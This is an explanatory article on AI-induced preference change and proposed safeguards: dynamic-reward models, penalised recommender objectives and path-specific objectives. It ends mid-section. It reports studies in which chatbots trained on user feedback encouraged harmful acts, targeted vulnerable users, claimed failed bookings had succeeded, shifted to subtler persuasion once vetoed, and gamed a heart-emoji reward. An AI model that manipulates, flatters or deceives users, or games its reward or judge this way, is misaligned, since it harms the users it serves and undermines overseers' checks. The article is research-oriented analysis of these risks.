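# Technical and regulatory safeguards against AI-induced preference change

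## What AI-induced preference change is and why training can reward it

AI-induced preference change is a change in what a person wants or values that would not have happened, or would have happened differently, without an AI system. Much of the early research on it concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products a person sees. Chatbots, AI companions and writing assistants raise the same issue, since people turn to them for advice, company and help with wording their opinions. Training can favour behaviour that alters what people like even if nobody intends it, for example when a developer trains a system only to keep people clicking or to produce answers that they rate highly.

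Researchers and legislators have proposed several kinds of safeguards. Some would change the training objective. Others would test finished models, tell users that AI is involved or which way a model leans, or ban manipulative techniques by law. All of them require an explanation of which preference changes are a problem and why ordinary training would produce them.

### Preferences, beliefs and behaviour

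The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher even when she is drinking coffee. Preferences differ from beliefs, which are about how the world is (the café is open), and from behaviour, which is what the person does (she walks in and orders). In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use two terms from psychology to separate preferences from beliefs. Preferences are conative states, which aim to bring something about, while beliefs are cognitive states, which describe what is there. They define preference broadly, to include any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking, so habits and gut reactions count. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences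 into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, for example when someone wants both to smoke and to live a long life.

Behaviour is imperfect evidence of people's preferences. Economists infer preferences from choices, but people can choose only among the available options. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys, but the answers vary with the wording. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, nobody can infer from observation both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it.

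Preferences guide people's choices, but people also come to like what they have chosen. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) draws a legal consequence from this. It warns that a system may distort a preference long before any harmful behaviour follows, so a rule that covers only behaviour may miss the distortion.

Researchers use the word "preference" loosely. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that it sometimes covers a user's beliefs, mood or personality traits, but they accept the vagueness for now. The field's models and experiments are vague in the same way, so some of the changes recorded as changes in preference are changes in belief.

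### Induced shifts, persuasion, learning and manipulation

Kanwal and Tran give an everyday example of an induced preference shift, in which YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over one weekend. The shift is induced only if her preferences depart from the baseline, which is the course they would have taken without the system's influence. If she would have become a fan anyway, by the same route, the recommendations shifted nothing. No one can observe the baseline, so researchers use a substitute. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses the preferences that a user would develop under random recommendations.

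Persuasion, learning and manipulation describe how a change comes about. If a friend sets out the running costs of two cars and you come to prefer the smaller one, your friend has persuaded you rationally. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) similarly describes rationally persuasive AI outputs as those likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviours, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

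When a commuter reads that her train line is closed and takes the bus instead, her beliefs have changed, but she still wants to arrive on time. Learning can also change preferences, as when someone takes a course on jazz hoping to come to enjoy it. Ashton and Franklin call this self-development, a voluntary change of preferences through knowledge or experience.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives an example of manipulation in which someone uses a chatbot to guilt-trip people into giving money to charity. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the process used to influence people. Rational persuasion leaves them free to scrutinise the evidence, while manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens their capacity to reason.

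These categories overlap because "induced shift" describes whether the system made a difference, while the other three describe how. A tutoring program that argues a pupil into caring about algebra induces a shift by rational persuasion. The feed that produced the obsessed fan may have worked through exposure alone, without argument or trickery.

Philosophers also disagree about where manipulation begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, writers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion, which leaves open whether everything in between qualifies. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* argues that the popular test, whether an influence bypasses a person's rationality, is both too narrow and too broad. Peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reason, while taking someone's word for something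 involves little conscious reasoning but hardly counts as being manipulated. Ashton and Franklin hold that manipulation doesn't require secrecy either, because a person can fall victim to it while knowing exactly how it works. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that even rational persuasion may cause harm while respecting a person's autonomy.

The notion of an induced shift is useful to engineers because they can apply it without judging intent or rationality. But even a large measured shift is not, by itself, evidence of wrongdoing.

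### How training scores a system

Developers of machine-learning systems mostly score what a system does rather than write out what it should do. The scoring rule is the reward function, and the system's way of choosing an action in each situation is its policy. In reinforcement learning, a training process tries out actions and adjusts the policy towards higher total reward. The reward for a video recommender might be one point per click.

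The total depends on the optimisation horizon, which is how far ahead the training counts. A myopic system has a horizon of one step, so only the next click matters. With a horizon of a hundred steps, a recommendation that earns nothing today can still produce a higher total if it leads to many clicks later.

Developers commonly train chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The reward function represents human preferences as the raters expressed them when they gave their ratings.

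According to Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper, recommenders traditionally optimised for immediate engagement, but platforms have increasingly optimised for long-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues explain that some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because a strong taste produces more engagement than a lukewarm one. A recommender scored on later clicks therefore gets a higher score if it moves users towards those tastes. Ashton and Franklin add that a recommender's predictions improve when its users become more predictable. Recommenders that optimise only for immediate engagement can shift users' preferences too.

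What the scoring favours is a separate question from how often AI changes real users' preferences. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative or undesirable influence in practice. The demonstrations that they and Ashton and Franklin could cite were mostly simulations.

### The dynamic-reward model

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what follows from each action, and one fixed reward function. When the reward function stands for a person's preferences, "fixed" means that the person never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP for short) the user can be in different states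 of mind, each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the user from one to another. Formally, the model is a tuple M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as what is on the screen.
- Θ is the set of states the user can be in. A single user state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions: preferences, beliefs, emotions.
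- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of the next world state and the next user state, given the present ones and the action. Influence enters here, because the action helps to determine the next θ.
- Rθ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. Rθ(s, a, s′) is the score that the user in state θ gives to action a when it leads from s to s′.

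Two versions of the same person can therefore score the same event differently. One version can also score events that happen while the person is in another state, much as a sober person can object in advance to what they will ask for when drunk.

In the model, the baseline is the course the user's states would follow if the system always did nothing. A policy influences the user if it produces a different course, or the same courses with different probabilities. An objective contains an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it influences the user. The definition deliberately includes side effects, so the incentive can exist even if the system is not "aiming" at the user's preferences.

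It also exposes a difficulty that a fixed reward function hides. For any one version of the user, the best policy is the one with the highest total score when only that version does the scoring. A version is reachable if some policy could bring it about, and a setting is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reachable version's scores. Someone must then decide whose scores count, because this cannot be derived from the mathematics. Treating the user's state as part of the world and writing a single reward function over everything does not avoid the decision, because that function still has to give weight to one version's scores or another's.

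### The conspiracy example

In Carroll and colleagues' main illustration, an AI system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if the system shows them to him, and otherwise keeps or returns to his original preferences.

With his original preferences, Bob scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and inaction at +10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at +100 and inaction at −100. The totals over three steps, starting from the original Bob, are as follows.

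| What the system does | Original Bob scores every step | Changed Bob scores every step | Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, three times | +30 | −300 | +30 |
| Influence, three times | −300 | +300 | +100 |

The two middle columns show the ambiguity. Original Bob's best policy is constant inaction, changed Bob's is constant influence, and no policy satisfies both.

The last column holds what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward. Each action receives its score from the user as he is at that moment, and training maximises the sum of Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t up to the horizon. This looks like a fair rule, since the person living through a moment is the one who judges it. At the first step original Bob gives the influencing action −100. He is now a conspiracy theorist, so the second such action earns +100 and brings the total to 0. The third brings it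 to 100. Inaction would have earned 10, then 20, then 30. With a horizon of two steps inaction still wins, by 20 to 0. With three, influence wins by 100 to 30, and every further step widens the gap by 90. (One table in the paper's appendix lists the example among cases where influence is optimal at any horizon. For real-time reward the two-step totals rule that out, and the main text agrees with them.)

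Recommenders trained for long-term engagement have roughly this objective. Each click is rewarded when it happens, so the reward in week ten depends on a person whom nine weeks of recommendations have helped shape. The objective doesn't explicitly reward or penalize changing users. Their reactions are part of the environment from which the system collects reward, so training can favor recommendations that lose clicks early if they make the user click enough more later.

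Influence yields more reward only because changed Bob is more generous. If he gave −100 to everything, influence would never yield more reward, as noted in the appendix. If he gave +20 for each exposure instead of +100, then by the same arithmetic influence would yield more reward from the thirteenth step.

A defender of real-time reward can accept that, if the scores are right, Bob is better off converted and the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this takes two assumptions. Scores must add up over time, and a score from one version of Bob must be worth as much as the same score from another. They grant the first for the sake of their own analysis, although philosophers contest it. The second is less secure because, in practice, the scores would come from clicks or ratings, which reflect biases and passing moods as well as preferences, and nothing ensures that +100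 means the same thing after Bob's conversion as it would have before.

One could object that if original Bob loathed the prospect, he should dislike it more the longer it would last, so his −100 should become more negative as the horizon lengthens, until conversion is no longer worthwhile. But changed Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores indefinitely. The scores would become votes cast to win instead of measures of what each version thinks of the action.

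The example proves only that a reasonable-looking objective can reward changing the user, in a setting where the modeller knows every score and every transition. It does not show how common such settings are. The example is also relevant beyond recommenders. In RLHF, raters judge an answer after reading it, so anything in the answer that sways them can raise its score. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbot flattery may partly come from this.

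### Why "no influence at all" cannot be the goal

A second example from the same paper shows the problem with forbidding all influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she would want her tired self to be nudged too. The model has the same states, transitions and numbers as in Bob's case, yet many people who would condemn the system that converts Bob would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the model's structure must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one wrong. Even Diana's case is arguable, because tired Diana may be entitled to her evening and the nudge may be paternalistic.

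Some services exist to change people. Part of a tutor's job is to change a pupil's interests and standards, and a therapy client pays for help with habits of thought that they may still defend. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main purpose may be beneficial influence. Kanwal and Tran extend the point to institutions, such as schools that deliberately cultivate fairness and tolerance and public-health campaigns that try to make people want to stop smoking. They also argue that a system that structures people's interactions is never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier than others.

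People also have preferences about their own preferences, called meta-preferences, and Ashton and Franklin base their case on them. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that gradually changed his taste would induce a preference shift he would welcome, while one that avoided doing so would hold him to a taste he wants to lose. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to society, arguing that a system that aligns people strongly to their past preferences will fit them less and less well as circumstances change.

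Safeguards should therefore aim to prevent the preference changes that people have good reason to reject, while allowing the ones they would welcome. Eliminating all influence is the wrong goal, and hardly possible for a system that people use every day. But a selective rule is much harder to write than a ban, and it leaves a loophole for developers, who can describe almost any influence on their users as beneficial.

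### What makes a safeguard workable

Whether a safeguard can prevent AI-induced preference change depends partly on whether anyone can measure that change. A preference shift is the difference between what a person wants now and what they would have wanted without the system, and only what they want now can be observed. Ashton and Franklin point out that when a recommender keeps learning, it is hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, whether the users have changed, or whether they have picked up the behaviour that the system rewards. Interviews are of limited help because the way people are asked can alter the preferences they report, as it did in decades of experiments reviewed by Kanwal and Tran.

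A safeguard may not change the outcome. An engineer can remove an incentive to shift users' preferences from a training objective and find that the system still shifts them as a side effect. Users can also read an accurate notice that makes no difference to what they come to want.

One test of a safeguard is how much less useful it makes the system. Switching the system off protects Bob completely, but it also leaves Diana on the couch and the pupil without a tutor. Several of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues examine protect users in this way, because in many of their examples doing nothing is the only policy that meets the objective.

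Rules against AI-induced preference change may be hard to enforce. The companies that run the systems hold most of the reward functions and records of user behaviour, and Carroll and colleagues expect these companies' economic incentives to conflict with users' well-being. If outsiders can't check whether a company follows a rule, the rule depends on the company's willingness to accept lower engagement.

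## Penalising predicted preference shifts during training

A developer could forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, then train the recommender to avoid the changes it has reason to distrust. Carroll and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this and tested it on simulated users. The developer uses logs of past recommendations and choices to learn how users' preferences change, and then simulates users under the new recommender. It compares their preferences with those that would result from a few kinds of change that seem harmless, and adds a penalty for the difference to the training objective.

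### Learning how preferences move

At each step the recommender shows the user a slate (a list of items), and the user picks one. The platform logs the slates and the picks but not the preferences behind them. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at step t as a vector uₜ (a list of numbers) and each item as a vector x of the same length. They model the user's engagement with an item as the dot product x·uₜ, which is high when the vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions.

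They infer preferences from picks by assuming a choice model, which is a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to pick each item. In their model, the probability of picking x is proportional to the share of the slate that x takes up, multiplied by e^(β x·uₜ). β sets how closely the person's picks follow her preferences. At β = 0 her preferences have no effect on what she picks, and at a high β she nearly always picks the item she likes best.

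They then train a neural network to predict each user's next pick from everything that user has seen and picked so far. The network outputs a probability distribution over the user's current preferences, and the choice model turns that distribution into predicted picks. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the recorded ones, so the network learns to estimate preferences without being given any.

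To forecast a user's preferences under a recommender that nobody has used yet, the developer runs the network forward. In each round, the network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender supplies a slate, and the choice model simulates the user's pick. The slate and the pick then join the history for the next round. The forecast is the average of many such runs.

Existing users complicate this, because earlier recommenders have already influenced them. If a user's tastes are already extreme, a forecast that starts today will show little further change. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two more networks. One infers the user's initial preferences from their later choices, and the other predicts how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The penalty depends on these counterfactual estimates, which were somewhat less accurate than the other estimates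 in their tests.

### Safe shifts and the penalised objective

Carroll and colleagues name some "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust, and flag any shift far from these as potentially unwanted. This lets them avoid defining bad changes.

One definition of a safe shift is no shift at all, which makes the user's initial preferences, u₀, the baseline for comparison. The paper calls this choice very crude. The other definition is the natural preference shift, which is how the user's preferences would develop under random recommendations. Ideally, "natural" would mean the shift of a person who can see and take in all the available content and has full control over how her tastes develop. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the paper substitutes random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's steering.

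To measure how far a recommender's effect departs from a safe shift, they ask whether the items that users pick under the recommender would also have pleased them if their preferences had followed the safe course:

D(u, v) = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ]

- xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender.
- uₜ is the user's preferences at that step under the new recommender.
- vₜ is the preferences the same user would have had at that step under the safe shift.
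- E is the average over the possible courses of events, and Σₜ adds up the steps.

The full objective is engagement minus two such distances. Write nₜ for the natural preferences at step t, and ν₁ and ν₂ for the weights that the developer gives to the two penalties:

Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ] − ν₁ D(u, u₀) − ν₂ D(u, n)

Each distance contains the engagement term xₜ·uₜ, so the terms can be collected. Engagement then has the weight 1 − ν₁ − ν₂, the initial preferences have ν₁ and the natural preferences have ν₂. Dividing through by the first weight, which must be positive, gives the form that Carroll and colleagues use in training:

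Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ + ν₁′ xₜ·u₀ + ν₂′ xₜ·nₜ]

In this form the recommender earns points for each pick from three versions of the user: the present one, the initial one and the one who would have developed under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally, which corresponds to penalties of one third each in the original form. (One algorithm listing in their appendix adds the distance to the reward, which would pay the recommender for shifting people. The derivation in the same appendix subtracts it.)

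In their simulation, all preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a user's preference starts at 130° and would drift to 80° under random recommendations, but a recommender shifts it to 270° and she picks items there. Each pick scores 1.00 under her current preference, −0.77 under her initial one and −0.98 under the one she would have had with random recommendations, for a total of −0.75. If her preference had stayed at 130° and she had picked items there, the scores would have been 1.00, 1.00 and 0.64, for a total of 2.64. An objective based on engagement alone gives both cases the same score.

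### Results on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues simulated a population of users whose initial preferences cluster around 130°. They made users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°, so that a recommender could get the most engagement from users at 270°. Users gradually adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see, and they expect future slates to resemble the latest one. A recommender can therefore shift users' preferences by filling their slates with one kind of content.

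The logs contained 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, and the researchers trained the preference model on 7,500 of them. They then trained recommenders with one-step and long horizons, each with and without the penalty. In the "oracle" condition, they trained the recommenders on the simulated users themselves and computed the penalty from the true rules by which those users' preferences changed. The scores below are totals over a trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

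| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gained the most engagement and drove most users to one region of the circle, away from where they began and from where they would have drifted on their own. The one-step recommender had the same effect, but weaker. With the penalty, users of the long-horizon recommender stayed much closer to their initial and natural preferences.

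The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement score from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but a company whose revenue depends on engagement would probably disagree. The one-step recommender without a penalty scored 5.71, so a company that still optimises for the next click would lose only about 8% by changing to the penalised long-horizon system.

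The rise in the summed score from 6.33 to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but it is not independent evidence that users are better off, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The plots of users' final preferences are better evidence, since they show directly that the penalty kept preferences closer to the safe shifts. Whether that is good for users depends on whether the shifts labelled safe are actually safe.

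The last row of the table also contains a result that the paper does not discuss. Under the penalised long-horizon recommender, users' picks scored higher by their initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). This is possible because D, unlike an ordinary distance, can fall below zero, and the objective rewards the recommender for pushing it there. A penalty that stopped at zero would remove that reward and reduce the risk of preference lock-in, in which a system holds people to what they used to want.

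No company knows exactly how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-horizon training using only simulated users generated by the learned model, then evaluated the results on the "real" simulated population. The sum rose from 3.36 without the penalty to 15.52 with it, while engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48, or 14%. Training with the imperfect learned model worked nearly as well as training with the "real" simulated users.

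The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. For the unpenalised recommender trained in this way, it estimated the sum of the scores at 7.17 when the true value was 3.36, and the score by natural preferences at +1.48 when the true value was −1.83. Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But a company that used these estimates to decide whether the unpenalised recommender was safe enough to release would have underestimated its harm.

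### Which assumptions could fail on a real platform

The method needs the right choice model, because different preferences can lead to the same picks. Someone who keeps choosing cookery videos may love cooking, or may take whatever is at the top of the list. Carroll and colleagues tested their estimates with a wrong setting of β and found that they were still good, although larger errors in β made them worse. They also found that a wrong choice model predicted picks less accurately, which developers could notice in real data. But their test varied only β in a formula that was otherwise correct, so it did not cover, for example, users who pick out of habit. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real users can close the app.

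Random recommendations are a doubtful proxy for how preferences would develop naturally, because a random slate reflects the platform's catalogue. If half the uploads are celebrity gossip, half of a "natural" feed is gossip. The simulation avoids this problem by spreading content evenly around the circle. It also makes natural shifts easier to estimate than they would be in practice, because in half of the logs the recommender showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time. A commercial platform that has always ranked its content would have to show some users random feeds to gather such data, or extrapolate far beyond its existing data.

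Natural changes are not always good either. If random recommendations would gradually draw someone into gambling videos, the objective rewards a recommender for picks that suit the taste they would have developed. The penalty also applies to changes that people would welcome. A recommender that gave Ashton and Franklin's mushroom-hater the taste he wants would lose points under his initial preferences. It would also lose points under his natural preferences, unless random recommendations would have had the same effect. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution, and describe the weighted sum as a way of hedging between imperfect definitions of value.

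Real people may also change in ways that the simulated users cannot, because real preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what people expect to see next. The researchers expect that capturing this would take far more, and more varied, data. They also say they designed the setting so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift people, which need not happen on every platform. The experiment therefore shows only that the method can reduce the problem where it is known to exist.

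A company could truthfully announce that it penalises preference shifts while setting the penalty weights, ν₁ and ν₂, close to zero. To assess the penalty, an outside auditor would need the weights, the logs and a working copy of the recommender. Path-specific objectives don't need these weights because they exclude reward gained through changed preferences from the score. The forecasts could also be useful without the penalty. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers compare the shifts that candidate recommenders would cause and investigate the outliers before release. This would not reduce engagement unless the company acted on what it found.

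### Filtering what language models learn from

The method does not carry over easily to chatbots, which produce free text instead of choosing from a catalogue. Random recommendations also have no obvious counterpart, since random answers would be useless and silence is an odd baseline for someone who has asked for advice. Developers can more easily control which conversations a model learns from, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that is enough.

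They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot. The conversations were short, with the training covering only one or two replies, and came in four kinds:

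- In therapy-style talks, users described temptations such as drinking, theft or violence, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did it, they had a good experience and rated later replies more highly.
- In booking requests, the booking tool always failed, but the user could not see the error.
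- In political questions, users revealed their own views and liked agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The chatbot encouraged drug use, left out the drawbacks of risky choices, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

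The researchers then made most therapy users sensible enough not to reward encouragement. Even when only 2% remained vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them from their described traits and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It learned this because treating the two groups differently earns the highest total reward. Average behaviour across all users would hardly reveal the problem.

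The first countermeasure was to add safety data, drawn from public collections of preferred and rejected answers, to the training material. This had little effect, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the material. In the therapy conversations, it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity without reducing the harmful behaviour.

The other countermeasure was a veto. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

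- a general instruction to identify harmful replies;
- a written set of principles to judge by;
- a five-point scale of harm, with removal of anything above 2;
- the general instruction again, but with the vetoed conversations kept as negative examples instead of discarded.

Vetoes often reduced the harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly best, and using the better ones together did not combine their benefits. In the booking conversations, the veto backfired because the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Users would soon have discovered the lie, but they may never notice that the chatbot talked them out of a trip.

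Williams and colleagues were surprised at how poorly the veto worked, and found that the reasons differed by setting. In the booking and advice conversations, the judge missed much of the harmful behaviour because it was subtle. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed. This kind of filter doesn't change the reward, so among the remaining conversations, those in which the chatbot goes furthest in telling users what they want to hear still get the best ratings, and each round of training pushes the chatbot in that direction.

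The experiment concerns influence on ratings and decisions more than lasting preference change. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more durable changes to what users value. They concede that some settings are unrealistic, particularly the one in which harmful choices reliably turn out well. When they tried conversations of up to 10 steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase much, so the experiment does not show how long-horizon training would affect a chatbot's users. The models date from 2024, so a stronger judge might do better today, although it would have to judge a more capable chatbot.

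One of their observations suggests a simpler precaution, which is to train on ratings from paid annotators instead of users. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotators who will rate its answers, so it cannot adapt to the weaknesses of a particular one, whereas users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation. Using annotators' ratings doesn't remove the incentive to sway the rater, but it makes targeting individuals much harder. It also costs more, because users rate answers for free.

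### Training on the reactions of real users

Companies have nonetheless trained chatbots on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart emoji from users of its Meta AI chatbot. About one message in a thousand received one. Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

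The version with the middle weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the version with no weight, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. Replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also began to say goodbye when there was no reason to, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score was supposed to measure.

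Meta's experience with filtering agrees with the simulated results. The reward model tended to score justified refusals lower, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from the training data with a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. They report that the gain in hearts came while "maintaining helpfulness and safety", but by their own figures the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the middle version and 16% in the strongest, and safety scores fell in both. They did not measure whether the chatbot changed what its users wanted.

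OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial before release liked the new model, so the trial did not reveal the problem.

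OpenAI's earlier statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and announced a plan to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help, since people may come to regret advice they liked at first. But the long-horizon recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation shifted users' preferences further than the one-step version did. If a company measures satisfaction only after months of use, the chatbot will already have influenced the people who answer.

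### Newer penalties

More recent work adds penalties or constraints to language-model training, but most of it targets the model's answers. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why training on human ratings can make a model more likely to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. They derive a correction that keeps the model as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, while preventing sycophancy from rising above its pre-RLHF level. A model trained this way could still change what its users want, for instance by giving accurate but one-sided advice. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) is another attempt to reduce sycophancy through training.

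*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studies evolving penalties in longer conversations with simulated users. The method penalises habits that raise a reward model's score without improving the answer, such as asking several questions at once or framing questions as a choice between options. Scores on a separate evaluation, MindEval, stayed high during training with these penalties. Spreading the reward over a whole conversation did not by itself prevent reward hacking. Such penalties can remove tricks once someone has identified them, but the booking experiment suggests that this may not be enough. In that experiment, the chatbot replaced a prohibited behaviour with a subtler one that the judge did not catch.

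A limited search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a system against forecast preference shifts and tests it on real users. The closest recent proposal is "bounded influence", from Kanwal and Tran. They compare a user's expected preferences under a system with those under a baseline system, add up the differences over time and limit the total. Carroll and colleagues' penalty allows a larger shift if it brings enough extra engagement, whereas a strict limit does not. Kanwal and Tran accept that preferences change naturally, and are mainly concerned with large or rapid shifts that the system causes, especially when these leave people worse off. They also say the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development, so someone still has to choose it.

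When preferences can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in the same fixed situation under each system. A company could try this without simulated users by randomly assigning people to two systems for some weeks, then offering both groups the same options. The difference between the groups' choices would estimate the average shift without assuming a choice model. The test could still miss a shift confined to 2% of users, and the company would learn of any harm only after exposing people to it.

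## Training objectives that remove the incentive to influence users

If a system is penalized for shifting users' preferences, it can still raise its score with a shift that brings in enough extra engagement to outweigh the penalty. A developer could instead change the score so that shifting preferences doesn't raise it, and then nobody has to decide how bad a given shift is.

Removing the incentive to change preferences and penalizing preference shifts also differ in how they treat changes that people would welcome. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. It suggests that the first is often better, because good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change what people want. If a news recommender's readers change their minds after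 a well-argued article, a penalty on preference shifts counts that against the recommender. An objective without the incentive ignores the change, but it also ignores accidental changes for the worse.

### Delicate state and causal influence diagrams

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. They suggest political beliefs as an example. Ranking political beliefs for a recommender to promote may be unethical, and a system with an incentive to change them could easily do harm. In other cases, designers may have a ranking but be unable to describe it reliably, or the law may forbid acting on it, as when a trading system could profit by moving a market price. They call the rest "robust", including the bandwidth that videos use, which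 a company can price exactly.

Leaving preferences out of the reward function does not make them safe. A recommender that earns points only for clicks still has an incentive to change preferences, because preferences affect clicks. A causal influence diagram makes such indirect incentives visible. It is a graph with nodes for the system's action, its reward and the relevant parts of the environment, and an arrow wherever one node directly influences another. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A simplified diagram for a video recommender might contain these paths:

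- recommendation → click now
- recommendation → user's preferences → later clicks
- recommendation → user's loyalty to the platform → later visits and clicks

A recommender system trained to get clicks has an incentive to shift users' preferences, because its recommendations affect those preferences, which in turn affect clicks. The developer can't remove either effect, but can train the system on a score calculated from an edited causal diagram, in which no path leads from the system's actions to the user's preferences, either directly or through other parts of the environment.

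### Scoring an action as if preferences had taken their default course

Ordinary training scores an action by U(a, Z(a)), and a path-specific objective replaces this with U(a, Z(ā)).

- a is the action under evaluation, and ā is a default action.
- Z(a) is the course that the delicate state takes after a, and Z(ā) is the course it would have taken after ā.
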